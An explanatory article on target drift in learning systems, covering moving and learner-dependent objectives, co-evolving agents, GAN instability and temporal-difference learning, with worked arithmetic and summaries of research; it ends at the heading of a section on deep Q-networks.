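# Target drift in learning systems: when the objective changes as the learner approaches it

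## Fixed targets, drifting targets and targets that depend on the learner

Target drift is a change in the objective people use to train or judge a learning system. The objective may be a label, an estimate of future reward, a test score or a threshold in a safety policy. Often it changes for reasons unrelated to the system, such as when markets shift or users pick up new habits. Statisticians and learning theorists have studied that situation for decades and know its limits fairly well. Sometimes, though, the objective changes because the system has improved. Then the usual assumption that training gradually brings a system closer to its objective can be wrong.

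The learner is the system being trained or improved, which may be a network, an agent, a language model, or an organisation adjusting its own performance. The target is whatever the learner is currently moving towards, or whatever people currently judge it against. An update is one correction of the learner towards the target. The learner has converged when it settles at a point where further training changes nothing, even if it has not reached the original goal.

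A household trying to earn enough money is an everyday example. Its position is its income, and its target is the income it considers sufficient. *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness* (Stutzer, 2003) used interviews in which residents of Switzerland stated the monthly income they would consider sufficient in their circumstances. When household income was 10% higher, the stated figure was about 4.2% higher. In a separate Swiss panel, which paired income in 1999 with the minimum people said they needed in 2000, the corresponding figure was 4.5%. So the target rises with household income, by a little under half as much in percentage terms. Stated aspirations were also 1.9% higher where average community income was 10% higher, for a given household income.

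These are correlations, and Stutzer points out that people who understate their income may also understate their needs. Still, the example contains both kinds of movement. The movement caused by the neighbours' pay rises is external drift, which would happen whatever the learner did. The target is also self-dependent, meaning that its position depends on the learner's current state, here the household's own income. The target sensitivity, b, is how far the target moves when the learner moves by one unit. In this example it is roughly 0.4 to 0.45 in proportional terms.

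*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical electricity-price predictor. In the standard machine-learning setting, a learner accumulates knowledge of something fixed, such as the function that maps inputs to labels, and is "done" once it performs almost as well as a learner that had known the function all along. The price predictor is never done, because the pattern behind electricity prices keeps changing. Its designers therefore train a new network from scratch at the end of every month, on the previous twelve months of data. This is external drift, but the target would also become self-dependent if traders relied on the forecasts heavily enough to move the price.

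### A target that moves on its own

Both cases reduce to one line of arithmetic. Let x(t) be the learner's position at step t, g(t) the target's position, and α the fraction of the gap that each update closes:

x(t+1) = x(t) + α(g(t) − x(t))

If the target is fixed at 1 and the learner starts at 0 with α = 0.5, it moves to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1.

If the target rises by v at every step, each update leaves a fraction 1 − α of the old gap, and the target's movement adds v. The gap settles at v/α, where each update removes as much as the movement adds. With v = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a gap that starts at 1 falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and eventually settles at 0.2. The learner then moves as fast as the target but stays 0.2 behind it.

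A larger α would cut the lag, but a real learner gets only a noisy reading of its target, and large steps copy more of the noise. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, bounds the total squared tracking error by a sum in which the noise term grows with the step size and the movement term is inversely proportional to its square. The step size that balances the two terms grows as the cube root of the target's total squared movement. In a simple model with Gaussian noise, and over a certain range of target movement, no method can improve on the resulting error bound by more than a constant factor, even if it uses future observations.

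Learning theory has a matching result for learners that sort examples into two classes. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1991) let the correct rule change slightly between one example and the next. They measured the drift rate as the probability that the old and new rules disagree about a random example. The highest drift rate that keeps the learner's chance of a mistake below some level ε is roughly ε²/d, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how rich the class of possible rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Because ε is squared, the target has to drift about four times more slowly to halve the error.

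The method behind the result ignores all but the most recent m examples and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. If the target rule were fixed, m examples would bring the error down to about d/m. But the target rule has changed since the older examples in the window were drawn, which adds an error of about m times the drift rate. The best window size balances the two errors, and the total is then about the square root of the product of d and the drift rate. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a class with d = 10 and a drift of one in a thousand per example needs a window of about 100 examples and has an error near 10%. Reducing the error to near 1% requires a drift of one in a hundred thousand.

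Better algorithms cannot do much about this. Helmbold and Long proved that for some common classes of rules, even a learner with unlimited computing power cannot tolerate drift above a constant times ε² divided by the number of dimensions. They illustrate the idea with a water truck rolling down a dusty road. The truck is either spraying or empty, with equal odds, and every minute someone picks a random point on the road and asks whether it is wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry. The learner can only guess about the first point picked behind the truck, but once it has checked that point, it can answer every later question correctly. With many independent trucks, each on its own road, these guesses add up to an error rate that no method can remove.

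Later work tightened these results without changing their general form. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) credits a 1999 result by Long with removing the logarithmic factor. The paper's own method does not need to know the drift rate, which is not available in practice. It uses the longest run of recent examples that a single rule still fits with few mistakes. *Finite sample learning of moving targets* (Vertovec, Margellos and Prandini, 2024) gives a guarantee with an added term for movement, equal to four times an upper bound on the average disagreement between past targets and the next one. This term is zero for a constant target.

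All three works assume that the sequence of targets does not depend on anything the learner does. Helmbold and Long have an adversary choose the whole sequence before the first example arrives, and Hanneke and colleagues likewise fix it independently of the data. The targets can therefore be chosen adversarially, but the guarantees do not carry over to targets that react to the learner.

### A target that responds to the learner

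Let the target be g = a + bx. Each update then multiplies the gap by 1 − α(1 − b). For small α, the gap shrinks only if b is below 1, and the learner then settles at x = a/(1 − b), the solution of x = a + bx. This is a fixed point, a state in which the learner already matches the target that the state produces.

The table takes a = 1 and α = 0.5. In every row the learner starts at 0 and the target starts at 1.

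| Target sensitivity b | Gap multiplied each step by | Learner after 20 steps | Gap after 20 steps | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | below 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.99 | 0.003 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 6.42 | 0.36 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 10.00 | 1 | none: the gap stays at 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 16.53 | 2.65 | none: the gap grows 5% a step |

The learner in the bottom row has travelled furthest, but it is further from its target than when it started. Anyone who recorded only the gap would conclude that it was getting worse. The gap is almost as misleading for b = 0.9. After 20 steps it has closed by about two thirds, so the learner appears to be on its way to the goal, but it passed the original target on its third step.

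Small steps matter because b can also be negative. Price forecasting is a standard example in economics, and *Convergence to Rational Expectations in Learning Models* (2021) analyzes a version in which the market price equals A minus B times the forecast, and each new forecast is the average of past prices. This could describe a crop market, where farmers who expect a high price plant more and the larger harvest pushes the price down. The forecast converges to A/(B + 1), which is a/(1 − b) with a = A and b = −B. Averaging makes the step size 1/t, and these shrinking steps protect the forecaster from overshooting. With b = −4 and a constant α of 0.5, each update would multiply the gap by −1.5, so the learner would overshoot by more each time. With α = 0.1, it settles at 0.2.

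Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, treated a much more general case, in which people's beliefs about how the economy moves influence how it actually moves. They showed that whether beliefs and reality converge depends on the behaviour of a particular differential equation. As the steps shrink, the scalar model approaches dx/ds = a − (1 − b)x, which settles if and only if b is below 1.

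A target can both drift and depend on the learner, and the effects then multiply. If a rises by v at every step while the target responds to the learner, the lag settles at v/(α(1 − b)). With v = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the lag is 0.2 when b is 0 and 2 when b is 0.9. Khodadadian's model covers this combination with many dimensions and noise. It requires the sensitivity to stay below 1 by a fixed margin, and its error bound grows without limit as that margin approaches zero.

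### Three ways to fail

A learner can fail by never reaching its target. External drift keeps the learner a constant distance behind. When the target depends on the learner, a sensitivity of exactly 1 preserves the original gap, and anything above 1 widens it. This failure is at least visible, because the gap never closes.

It is harder to notice when the learner reaches a different target from the one it started with. With b = 0.5, the learner settles at 2 and the gap goes to zero, so training has succeeded by every internal measure. Only someone who remembers that the target started at 1 could object, and the change may not be a problem. A household that ends up with a higher income than it first hoped for has no obvious complaint. Whether 2 is better or worse than 1 depends on the original goal and can't be determined from the equation.

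The remaining failure occurs when the target always equals the learner's position. If a = 0 and b = 1, then g = x, so the gap is zero wherever the learner is, and updates don't move the learner. If the readings are noisy, the learner wanders and the target moves with it, yet the record shows success throughout.

In a less extreme case, evaluators set the target partway between an original goal c and the learner's present position x, so that g = (1 − b)c + bx. If b is below 1, the fixed point is still c, and a learner that trains for long enough reaches it. But the measured gap is only 1 − b times the true distance. With b = 0.9, a learner one unit short of the goal appears to be 0.1 short, and an evaluator with a tolerance of 0.1 would stop training immediately.

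A closed gap between learner and target is therefore less informative than it seems. The gap is zero whether they meet at 1, at 2 or at any other point to which the target has followed the learner. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of the target's earlier positions.

### Movement, quiet redefinition and gaming

A moving target is not a fault in itself. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) note in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* that ordinary gradient descent, which trains nearly all neural networks, has a moving objective in one sense. At each step, it replaces the function it is minimising with a straight-line approximation at the learner's current position, then minimises that approximation plus a penalty for moving far. The step changes the learner's position and therefore the approximation, so the next step has a different objective.

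Gradient descent also fits the scalar model. For a function f with slope f′(x), each update moves x towards the target g = x − f′(x). The sensitivity of that target is 1 minus the curvature of f, which is below 1 wherever the function curves upwards, as it does around an ordinary minimum. The target depends on the learner at every step, but the procedure still works because one fixed function generates all the targets. Targets also move in bootstrapping, which trains a prediction towards a target containing another of the learner's own predictions. Fu and colleagues isolated this movement and found that it caused no significant instability.

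People also move targets on purpose, often for good reasons. A piano teacher sets harder pieces as the pupil improves, and researchers replace a benchmark that every new model passes. Such changes mislead people only if someone compares results on the old and new targets as though the targets were the same. A redefinition is quiet when people make that comparison, even if the change is public. For example, an organisation can announce a new definition in a footnote and still draw one unbroken line through the old and new figures.

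A single person's target can also drift. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier judged not blue. The effect persisted despite a warning that blue dots would become rarer, an instruction to be consistent, and an offer of money for following that instruction. The first experiment's analysis included only 21 students, but the pattern recurred with other materials. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people playing the part of an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

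An institution that reduces a problem may not notice its progress, because it counts more things as part of the problem as cases become rarer. Conversely, when the experimenters made blue dots more common, participants became stricter about what counted as blue. If the same holds for harms and failures, a worsening situation could look stable because people would become stricter about what counts as a failure. Levari and colleagues treat only some of these shifts as errors. A shopper who finds few yellow bananas should start counting speckled ones as ripe, but a radiologist who finds few tumours should not start counting other things as tumours.

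Target drift also differs from the gaming of a fixed proxy, usually discussed as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A school that drills its pupils on the known questions of an unchanging exam raises their marks without teaching them much. The exam is the same, but its marks no longer reliably reflect what pupils know. If the exam board instead lowers the pass mark after a bad year, the criterion has moved, even if the pupils know exactly what earlier pupils knew. In the scalar model, a gamed proxy is a target with b = 0 in the wrong place.

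One can often tell drift from drilling by marking last year's papers against this year's criterion. If the results change, the criterion has drifted. If they do not, the marks may still overstate what the pupils know, but checking this requires other evidence of their knowledge. Freezing the exam stops drift but not drilling, and it may even help pupils who drill, because they get more years to study the same questions.

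## Learners that move one another's targets, 1959 to 2023

Many learning systems contain several learners, and each one's progress moves the targets of the others. For example, an opponent who is also learning gets harder to beat without anyone changing the rules.

### Samuel's frozen opponent

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, dealt with this problem in a checkers program he described in 1959. The program judged board positions with a scoring formula, a weighted sum of features such as piece advantage. After some unsuccessful attempts to have it learn while playing both sides, Samuel split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept its formula fixed during each game so that Alpha's opponent would not change mid-game.

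If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta took over Alpha's current formula. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark. Three black marks were usually treated as a sign that Alpha was stuck, and the program then set Alpha's largest weight to zero.

In the first test series, Alpha won three of its first seven games, then six, five and two in the next three sets of seven. Its play improved throughout, from extremely poor at the start to approaching that of a better-than-average player in the last seven games, when its record was worst. Seven games is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. Beta inherited Alpha's improvements after each win, so a win showed only that Alpha was ahead of a recent version of itself. Samuel expected wins to become rarer as improvements became harder to find.

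In the second series, Beta adopted Alpha's formula only after Alpha had won a majority of games, so that one lucky win could not pass on a bad formula. Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the first series. Samuel warned that the two records were not strictly comparable. Beta changed less often in the second series, partly by design and partly because a programming error stopped it from adopting Alpha's formula during some of the tests, so Alpha's better record may not mean that it played better.

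Samuel could also evaluate Alpha without relying on Beta. He could switch off the learning, run Alpha through published games between masters, and count how many legal moves it ranked above and below the master's choice.

Alpha, the learning player in Arthur Samuel's checkers program (1959), adjusted the weights in its scoring formula by comparing the score it had saved for a board with a score it computed a move later by looking ahead. If the weights had changed in between, the two scores weren't comparable, and early versions of the program oscillated. Samuel fixed this by recomputing the saved score with the new weights. Later value-learning methods address a related problem with target networks, which are frozen copies of the network being trained.

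### Hidden units and the herd effect

The learners can also be parts of a single network. A hidden unit is an internal element of a neural network that combines its inputs into a feature for other units to use. Backpropagation, the standard training method, works out how each weight contributed to the network's error and adjusts all the weights together. In *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (1990), Fahlman and Lebiere argued that this creates a "moving target problem", in which the error signal that defines a hidden unit's task changes whenever other units change.

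Fahlman and Lebiere (1990) illustrated the moving target problem with what they called the herd effect. Suppose a network's hidden units have to perform two sub-tasks, A and B. Any unit could do either, but the units cannot coordinate directly. If A produces the larger error signal, they all tend to move towards A. Once they have solved A several times over, B is the only remaining source of error, so they all move towards B, and the error on A returns. Usually the herd eventually splits and covers both tasks, but this can take a long time.

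Randomness helps keep the units from moving as a herd. If ten units each switched to B independently with probability one half, the chance of all ten leaving A together would be only 1 in 1,024. Networks start with random weights for this reason, but Fahlman and Lebiere noted that the initial differences tend to fade during training.

Their remedy, cascade-correlation, trains one hidden unit at a time:

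1. The network starts without hidden units, and training adjusts the direct connections from inputs to outputs until the error stops falling.
2. A new candidate unit receives the inputs and the outputs of all earlier hidden units. Training adjusts its incoming weights so that its output varies as closely as possible with the network's remaining error.
3. The candidate joins the network, and its incoming weights are frozen from then on. Training then readjusts the connections to the outputs, and the cycle repeats until the error is low enough.

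The quantity maximised in the second step is

S = Σₒ | Σₚ (Vₚ − V̄)(Eₚ,ₒ − Ēₒ) |

where Vₚ is the candidate's output on example p, Eₚ,ₒ is the remaining error at output o, and the bars denote averages over examples. Nothing else in the network changes during this step, so the errors E stay the same and the candidate has a fixed target. In practice, several candidates with different starting weights train side by side, and the best one joins the network.

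The main test was the two-spirals problem, in which a network has to separate 194 points lying on two interlocking spirals. Fahlman and Lebiere ran cascade-correlation 100 times, and it succeeded every time, with an average of 15 hidden units and 1,700 passes through the data. In the best earlier results, Lang and Witbrock's network also had 15 hidden units, but it needed 20,000 passes with standard backpropagation, or 8,000 with quickprop, an algorithm of Fahlman's that chooses better step sizes. The difference in computation was larger. Cascade-correlation took about 19 million multiply-and-add steps, compared with 438 million for quickprop and 1.1 billion for backpropagation.

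The results are less clear for the parity problem, in which a network has to report whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. With eight inputs, cascade-correlation took 357 passes on average and built four or five hidden units. Standard backpropagation took about 2,000 passes with 16 hidden units, but quickprop needed only about 86 with the same number. Quickprop changes all the weights at once, so simultaneous training with better step sizes needed about a quarter as many passes as training one unit at a time. A pass takes less computation in a smaller network, but the result is not evidence that moving targets were the main obstacle.

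None of these comparisons isolates the moving-target effect. Trevithick lists this as a weakness in a short review that shares its title, *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, with the original paper. *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) suggests that quickprop might account for the faster training. Quickprop cannot explain all of the speedup on two spirals, because quickprop alone still needed almost five times as many passes as cascade-correlation. But cascade-correlation also grows the network gradually, chooses among several candidates and trains hidden units on a different objective, and any of these could have contributed.

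In *Experimental analysis of input weight freezing in constructive neural networks*, Kwok and Yeung (1993) compared growing networks that differed only in whether they used freezing. They tested them on artificial classification problems and identified drawbacks to freezing. They considered earlier evidence from cascade-correlation inconclusive because the effect of freezing differed between problems. Prechelt (1996) tested another feature, feeding each hidden unit into later ones, and found that networks did slightly better without it across 42 datasets. Moving targets do occur inside a network, but these experiments do not establish how much time they waste or that freezing is generally the best response.

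Hidden units can do only limited harm by moving one another's targets, because they are all reducing the same total error. One fixed function generates all the moving targets. If the steps are small enough, each one lowers the total error, so the units cannot keep undoing one another's work. Most modern networks train all their layers at once. When learners have separate objectives, small steps no longer guarantee that the total error falls.

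### Agents whose targets depend on other agents

The scalar model from the previous section extends to two learners at positions x and y. Let the first learner's target be a + b₁y and the second's a + b₂x, so each learner influences its own target only through the other. For small steps, the pair settles if the product b₁b₂ is below 1. If it is above 1, the learners generally push each other farther from equilibrium. The pair still settles if b₁ is 1.5 and b₂ is 0.5, since the product is 0.75.

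Vidal and Durfee (2018), in *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents*, developed a model of this kind for agents that choose among separate actions. An agent's decision function gives the action it takes in each state of the world. Its target function gives the action it should take, given what the other agents currently do. The agent's error is the probability that the two functions disagree in a random state. When other agents learn, the agent's best action can change, and Vidal and Durfee call this the "moving target function problem".

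They define volatility as the probability that an agent's correct action in a given state changes from one step to the next. In one example, an agent has 20 possible actions and never abandons a correct one. It replaces every wrong action at each step and finds the right one with probability 0.3. If its target stayed fixed, its error would shrink by 30% a step towards zero. With a volatility of 0.2, the model gives

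e(t+1) ≈ 0.2 + 0.545 e(t)

and the error settles at 0.44. The agent keeps learning at the same rate, yet it ends up acting wrongly almost half the time.

Vidal and Durfee make the volatility depend on other learners by adding impact, the probability that one agent's change of action changes another agent's correct action. Suppose two such agents affect each other equally and find the right action with probability 0.2. For small errors, the model multiplies the error at each step by 0.8 plus the impact. At an impact of 0.1, the error shrinks by 10% a step and disappears. At 0.3, it grows and eventually settles near 0.38. The boundary between these outcomes is an impact of 0.2, where each agent disrupts the other as fast as the other can learn.

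If the impacts differ, their product has to be below 0.04. One agent can therefore disrupt the other almost every time it changes, provided the effect in the opposite direction is weak enough. The less affected agent settles, and the other then has a nearly fixed target. In Vidal and Durfee's plot, final error is likewise low wherever at least one impact is low, and it rises abruptly beyond that region.

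These calculations assume that one agent's chance of being right doesn't depend on whether the other is right. The assumption fails in their matching game, where two agents try to choose the same action. If one plays left and the other right, and both correct themselves completely, they swap actions and still don't match, and they can go on swapping forever. If one agent always changes and the other changes half the time, the expected error halves at each step. The second agent does best by not learning, as Beta did during a game of checkers.

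Vidal and Durfee also tested their model on a simulated market in which two sellers learned to set one of 20 prices and a buyer always chose the cheaper offer. The error of the seller they tracked started at 0.5. It fell when the rival learned slowly, and rose before falling when the rival learned faster. In every case the error eventually came close to zero as prices reached the sellers' cost, so the market became stable even though both sellers' targets had moved along the way. The model reproduced the general shape of these curves, although the observed errors took longer to start falling. This is moderate support at best, because Vidal and Durfee chose the learning and change rates by experiment.

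### The xy game and generative adversarial networks

Two learners with opposed goals may never reach a stable state, even in a very simple game. One player chooses a number x and tries to make the product xy as small as possible. The other chooses y and tries to make it as large as possible. At x = y = 0, neither can gain by moving alone, so this is the equilibrium. Suppose both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time:

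x(t+1) = x(t) − ηy(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + ηx(t)

Squaring and adding the two lines gives

x(t+1)² + y(t+1)² = (1 + η²)(x(t)² + y(t)²)

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at each step. With η = 0.1, this is an increase of about 0.5% per step, so after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far away as when they started. They spiral outward, taking about 63 steps per lap, and each lap is 37% wider than the last.

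Each player follows its own gradient. When y is positive, x falls. Once x is negative, y falls too, and once y is negative, x rises again. Smaller steps slow the outward movement but don't stop it. With η = 0.01 and ten times as many steps, the distance grows by about 65%. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle at a constant distance. They do approximately the same if they take turns and each responds to the other's latest move.

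One remedy is the extragradient method, in which each player responds to where the other is about to be. Each first computes a trial step for both players, then moves from its original position using the gradient at the trial point. Each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. With the same goals and step size as before (η = 0.1), the players end 1,000 steps at about 0.7% of their original distance.

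Generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, pair two learners. A generator produces artificial examples, such as images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to make its examples harder to distinguish. If the generator improves, the discriminator needs new ways to tell the examples apart, and these change what the generator has to do.

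A tiny generative adversarial network reduces exactly to the xy game. Every real example is the number 0, and the generator always produces the number x. The discriminator gives any number z a fakeness score of yz, where it can adjust the slope y. The fake example's score minus the real example's score is therefore xy. The discriminator is trained to increase this difference and the generator to reduce it. At x = 0 the generator copies the data perfectly, but simultaneous gradient steps carry x past 0 and then back past it again.

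Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin used a closely related example in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) to show that unregularised training does not always converge. They also showed that certain penalties on the discriminator's gradient restore convergence near the equilibrium. In the xy game, such a penalty pulls y towards zero and damps the rotation. The game explains one source of instability, but real networks can also fail in other ways, such as producing only a few kinds of image.

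### Measuring progress against opponents that also improve

Competitive co-evolution replaces the two players with two populations. Each generation, the strategies in one population compete against those in the other, and the most successful produce the next generation, with small random changes. Each population's target is to beat the current members of the other.

A win rate near 50% then doesn't show whether the populations are improving. Both may be improving at the same speed, both may have stopped improving, or both may be cycling through tactics, beating the latest opponents with ones that earlier opponents could counter. Elo ratings, which many games use to rank players, have the same limitation. A player rated d points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). The score depends only on the difference, so two players rated 1,000 each have an expected score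 of 50% against each other, as do two players rated 3,000.

In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Cliff and Miller used simulated pursuers and evaders and proposed testing the best individuals of each generation against opponents from earlier generations. If a pursuer catches the current evaders half the time but catches nearly all the older ones, both sides have probably improved. If some much older evaders escape, the pursuers may have lost an ability they once had. The method requires saving the old opponents.

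In *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997), Rosin and Belew used a "hall of fame" that keeps the best individual from each generation. New individuals compete against a sample of these past champions as well as current opponents. Rosin and Belew tested it, along with two other techniques, on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. The hall of fame slows the target down. If it contains 100 champions and counts them equally, a new champion changes only about 1% of the test, whereas the whole test changes if it consists of a single opponent and that opponent is replaced. But the hall contains only strategies the system has already found, so an individual that does well against it can still lose to a new strategy.

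A population can also get worse while beating its predecessor at every step. Watson and Pollack studied this with simple "number games" in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001). In one of them, a strategy is a pair of numbers, higher numbers are better, and two strategies compete only on the number where they are closest. Suppose Q = (6, 8), P = (2, 9) and R = (3, 6). P and Q are closest on the second number, so P beats Q by 9 to 8. R and P are closest on the first, so R beats P by 3 to 2. If a population moves from Q to P to R, the contest results alone would suggest two improvements, but it ends up worse than Q on both numbers.

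Q also beats R, so the three strategies form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Games with such cycles are non-transitive. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) showed how to split the results of a two-player game into a part that ratings can explain and a cyclic part that they cannot. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves have the same average result and therefore the same rating, so the ratings always predict an even contest, although the outcome is certain whenever the moves differ. Balduzzi and colleagues pointed out that improvement in such games has no clear meaning without specified opponents. They proposed training a diverse population instead of looking for a single best agent. A mixture of strategies can be stable where no single strategy is. The same idea arises for predictive models whose data respond to them.

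*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) describes how Vinyals and colleagues used a population of this kind to train AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's agent for the strategy video game StarCraft II. The population, called a "league", contained main agents, which had to play well against everyone, and exploiters, which looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. The system regularly added frozen copies of these agents to the league as permanent opponents. Main agents faced both current and past players, and more often faced the ones they struggled against.

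In a comparison of training methods, plain self-play produced agents with a high Elo rating that were more likely to lose to earlier versions, so a highly rated agent can still forget. Outside the league, AlphaStar played people on the game's public servers and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Those games gave evidence of skill against humans, which ratings within the league could not provide.

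A program can beat strong human players and still have a weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that had learned mainly through self-play. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker but lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle like P, Q and R. KataGo's rating was accurate for the opponents it was based on, but it was a poor guide to results against an opponent that self-play had never produced. Human experts later learned the attacker's method and used it to beat strong Go programs without a computer's help.

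## Value estimates trained on their own predictions, 1988 to 2026

A learner can move its own target without an opponent or partner. One example is temporal-difference learning, a method for predicting future reward that Richard Sutton set out in 1988. The learner corrects each prediction towards its own later prediction, much as Samuel's checkers program did. Many reinforcement-learning systems, which learn from rewards by trial and error, rely on this method. Researchers understand it better than most cases where the target depends on the learner, because in simple versions they can calculate the target sensitivity and prove whether the learner converges.

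### How the update works

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy, with a reward n steps away multiplied by γⁿ. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size, and a state from which the agent earns 1 at every step forever has a value of 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

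One way to learn V(s) is to start in s many times, wait for all the rewards and average the totals. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by using the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. After one step from s to s′ with reward r, the learner makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

where α is the step size. The target is r + γV(s′). Only r comes from the environment, and the rest is the learner's own current estimate for the next state, so this is bootstrapping.

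Suppose an agent always moves from state A to state B and then finishes, earning a reward of 1 on the last step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the true values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. Both estimates start at 0, and the step size α is 0.5. The target for A is 0.9 times the current estimate for B. On the first run, that target is 0, so the estimate for A stays at 0 while the estimate for B rises to 0.5. On the second run, the target for A is 0.45, and the estimate for B rises to 0.75. On the third run, the target for A is 0.675. It keeps rising towards 0.9 only because the estimate for B is improving. This movement is useful because the original target of 0 was wrong.

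### Why a lookup table converges

Suppose the learner keeps a lookup table with a separate estimate for each state, and no estimate is wrong by more than Δ. The reward in each target is right on average, and the discounted estimate of the next state's value is wrong by at most γΔ. If the learner replaces every entry with its average target, the largest error falls to at most γΔ after one round, γ²Δ after two, and so on. An error of 10 falls below 0.1 within 44 rounds if γ is 0.9, and within 459 if γ is 0.99. Real updates are partial and noisy, but the table still converges to the true values if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the learner keeps visiting every state.

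A state that always leads back to itself with a reward of 1 fits the scalar model exactly. The target is 1 + γV, so b = γ, and the fixed point is 1/(1 − γ).

The argument also covers agents that are still learning which actions are best. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Its target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. If no number in a list changes by more than Δ, the largest can't either, so each round still reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof of the same property for "soft" Q-learning, which uses a smooth approximation of the maximum.

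### Two states that share a weight

Most interesting problems have too many states to list in a table. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so it can estimate values for states it has never visited. But updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, possibly including the one used to compute the target.

Two states and one weight are enough to show the danger. The learner estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w. The agent moves back and forth between them and never earns anything, so both true values are 0, and w = 0 represents them perfectly. Suppose the learner trains only on the outward step, from state 1 to state 2. The reward is 0 and the estimate for the next state is 2w, so the target is 2γw:

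w ← w + α(2γw − w)

The target sensitivity b is therefore 2γ. Each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), so w grows without limit if γ is above 0.5.

Josiah Hanna, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses this example in lecture slides with w = 10, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. The target starts at 19.8. The first update raises w to 10.98, which raises the target to 21.74, so the gap between the two grows from 9.8 to 10.76. The value of w is about 25 after 10 updates, 1,070 after 50, and 115,000 after 100.

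If γ is exactly 0.5, the target always equals w, so if w starts at 10, it stays at 10, even though both true values are 0.

In 1995, Leemon Baird published a simple example in which the weights in Q-learning grow without limit. Two years later, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that temporal-difference learning with linear estimates, which are weighted sums of fixed features, converges if the data come from running the policy being evaluated.

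The two-state example shows why the source of the data matters. An agent that runs the policy takes the return step, from state 2 to state 1, as often as the outward step. The return step has an estimate of 2w and a target of γw. Because the estimate changes by 2 for each unit of w, the update is

w ← w + 2α(γw − 2w)

With the same γ and α as before, the return step multiplies w by 0.798 and the outward step multiplies it by 1.098. A round trip multiplies it by about 0.88, so w shrinks to 0.

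Data from a different policy may contain few return steps, because that policy usually leaves state 2 by another action. The weight w still shrinks by about 4% per cycle with two outward updates for each return update, but grows by about 6% with three. So the data can differ somewhat from what the policy would produce without making w grow.

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, give a general sufficient condition for linear estimates to converge when the steps shrink. For every setting of the weights, γ times the root-mean-square estimate over the states one step later must be smaller than the root-mean-square estimate over the sampled states. If the learner samples only state 1, 2γ|w| must be less than |w|, so γ must be below 0.5. If the agent runs the policy for a long time, the states one step later have the same distribution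 as the current ones, so the two averages are equal and any γ below 1 satisfies the condition.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "deadly triad" for the combination of function approximation (such as shared weights), bootstrapping, and off-policy data, meaning data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Removing any of the three stops the growth in the example. With a separate entry for each state, the estimate for state 2 stays at 20, so the estimate for state 1 settles at 19.8, which is wrong but finite. With data from the policy being evaluated, w shrinks to 0. Without bootstrapping, the target is the total reward the agent received, which is 0, and every update shrinks w by 10%.

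The argument for lookup tables does not apply to shared weights because the two steps of each update reduce different measures of error. Fu and colleagues explain that the Bellman update shrinks the largest error over all states, while fitting shared weights minimises the average squared error over the sampled states. In the example, the estimates start at 10 and 20. The Bellman update turns them into targets of 19.8 and 9.9, so the largest error falls from 20 to 19.8. The learner then fits w to the target for state 1 alone. This sets w to 19.8 and the estimate for state 2 to 39.6, so the largest error is almost double what it was at the start.

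### The deep Q-network and its frozen copy

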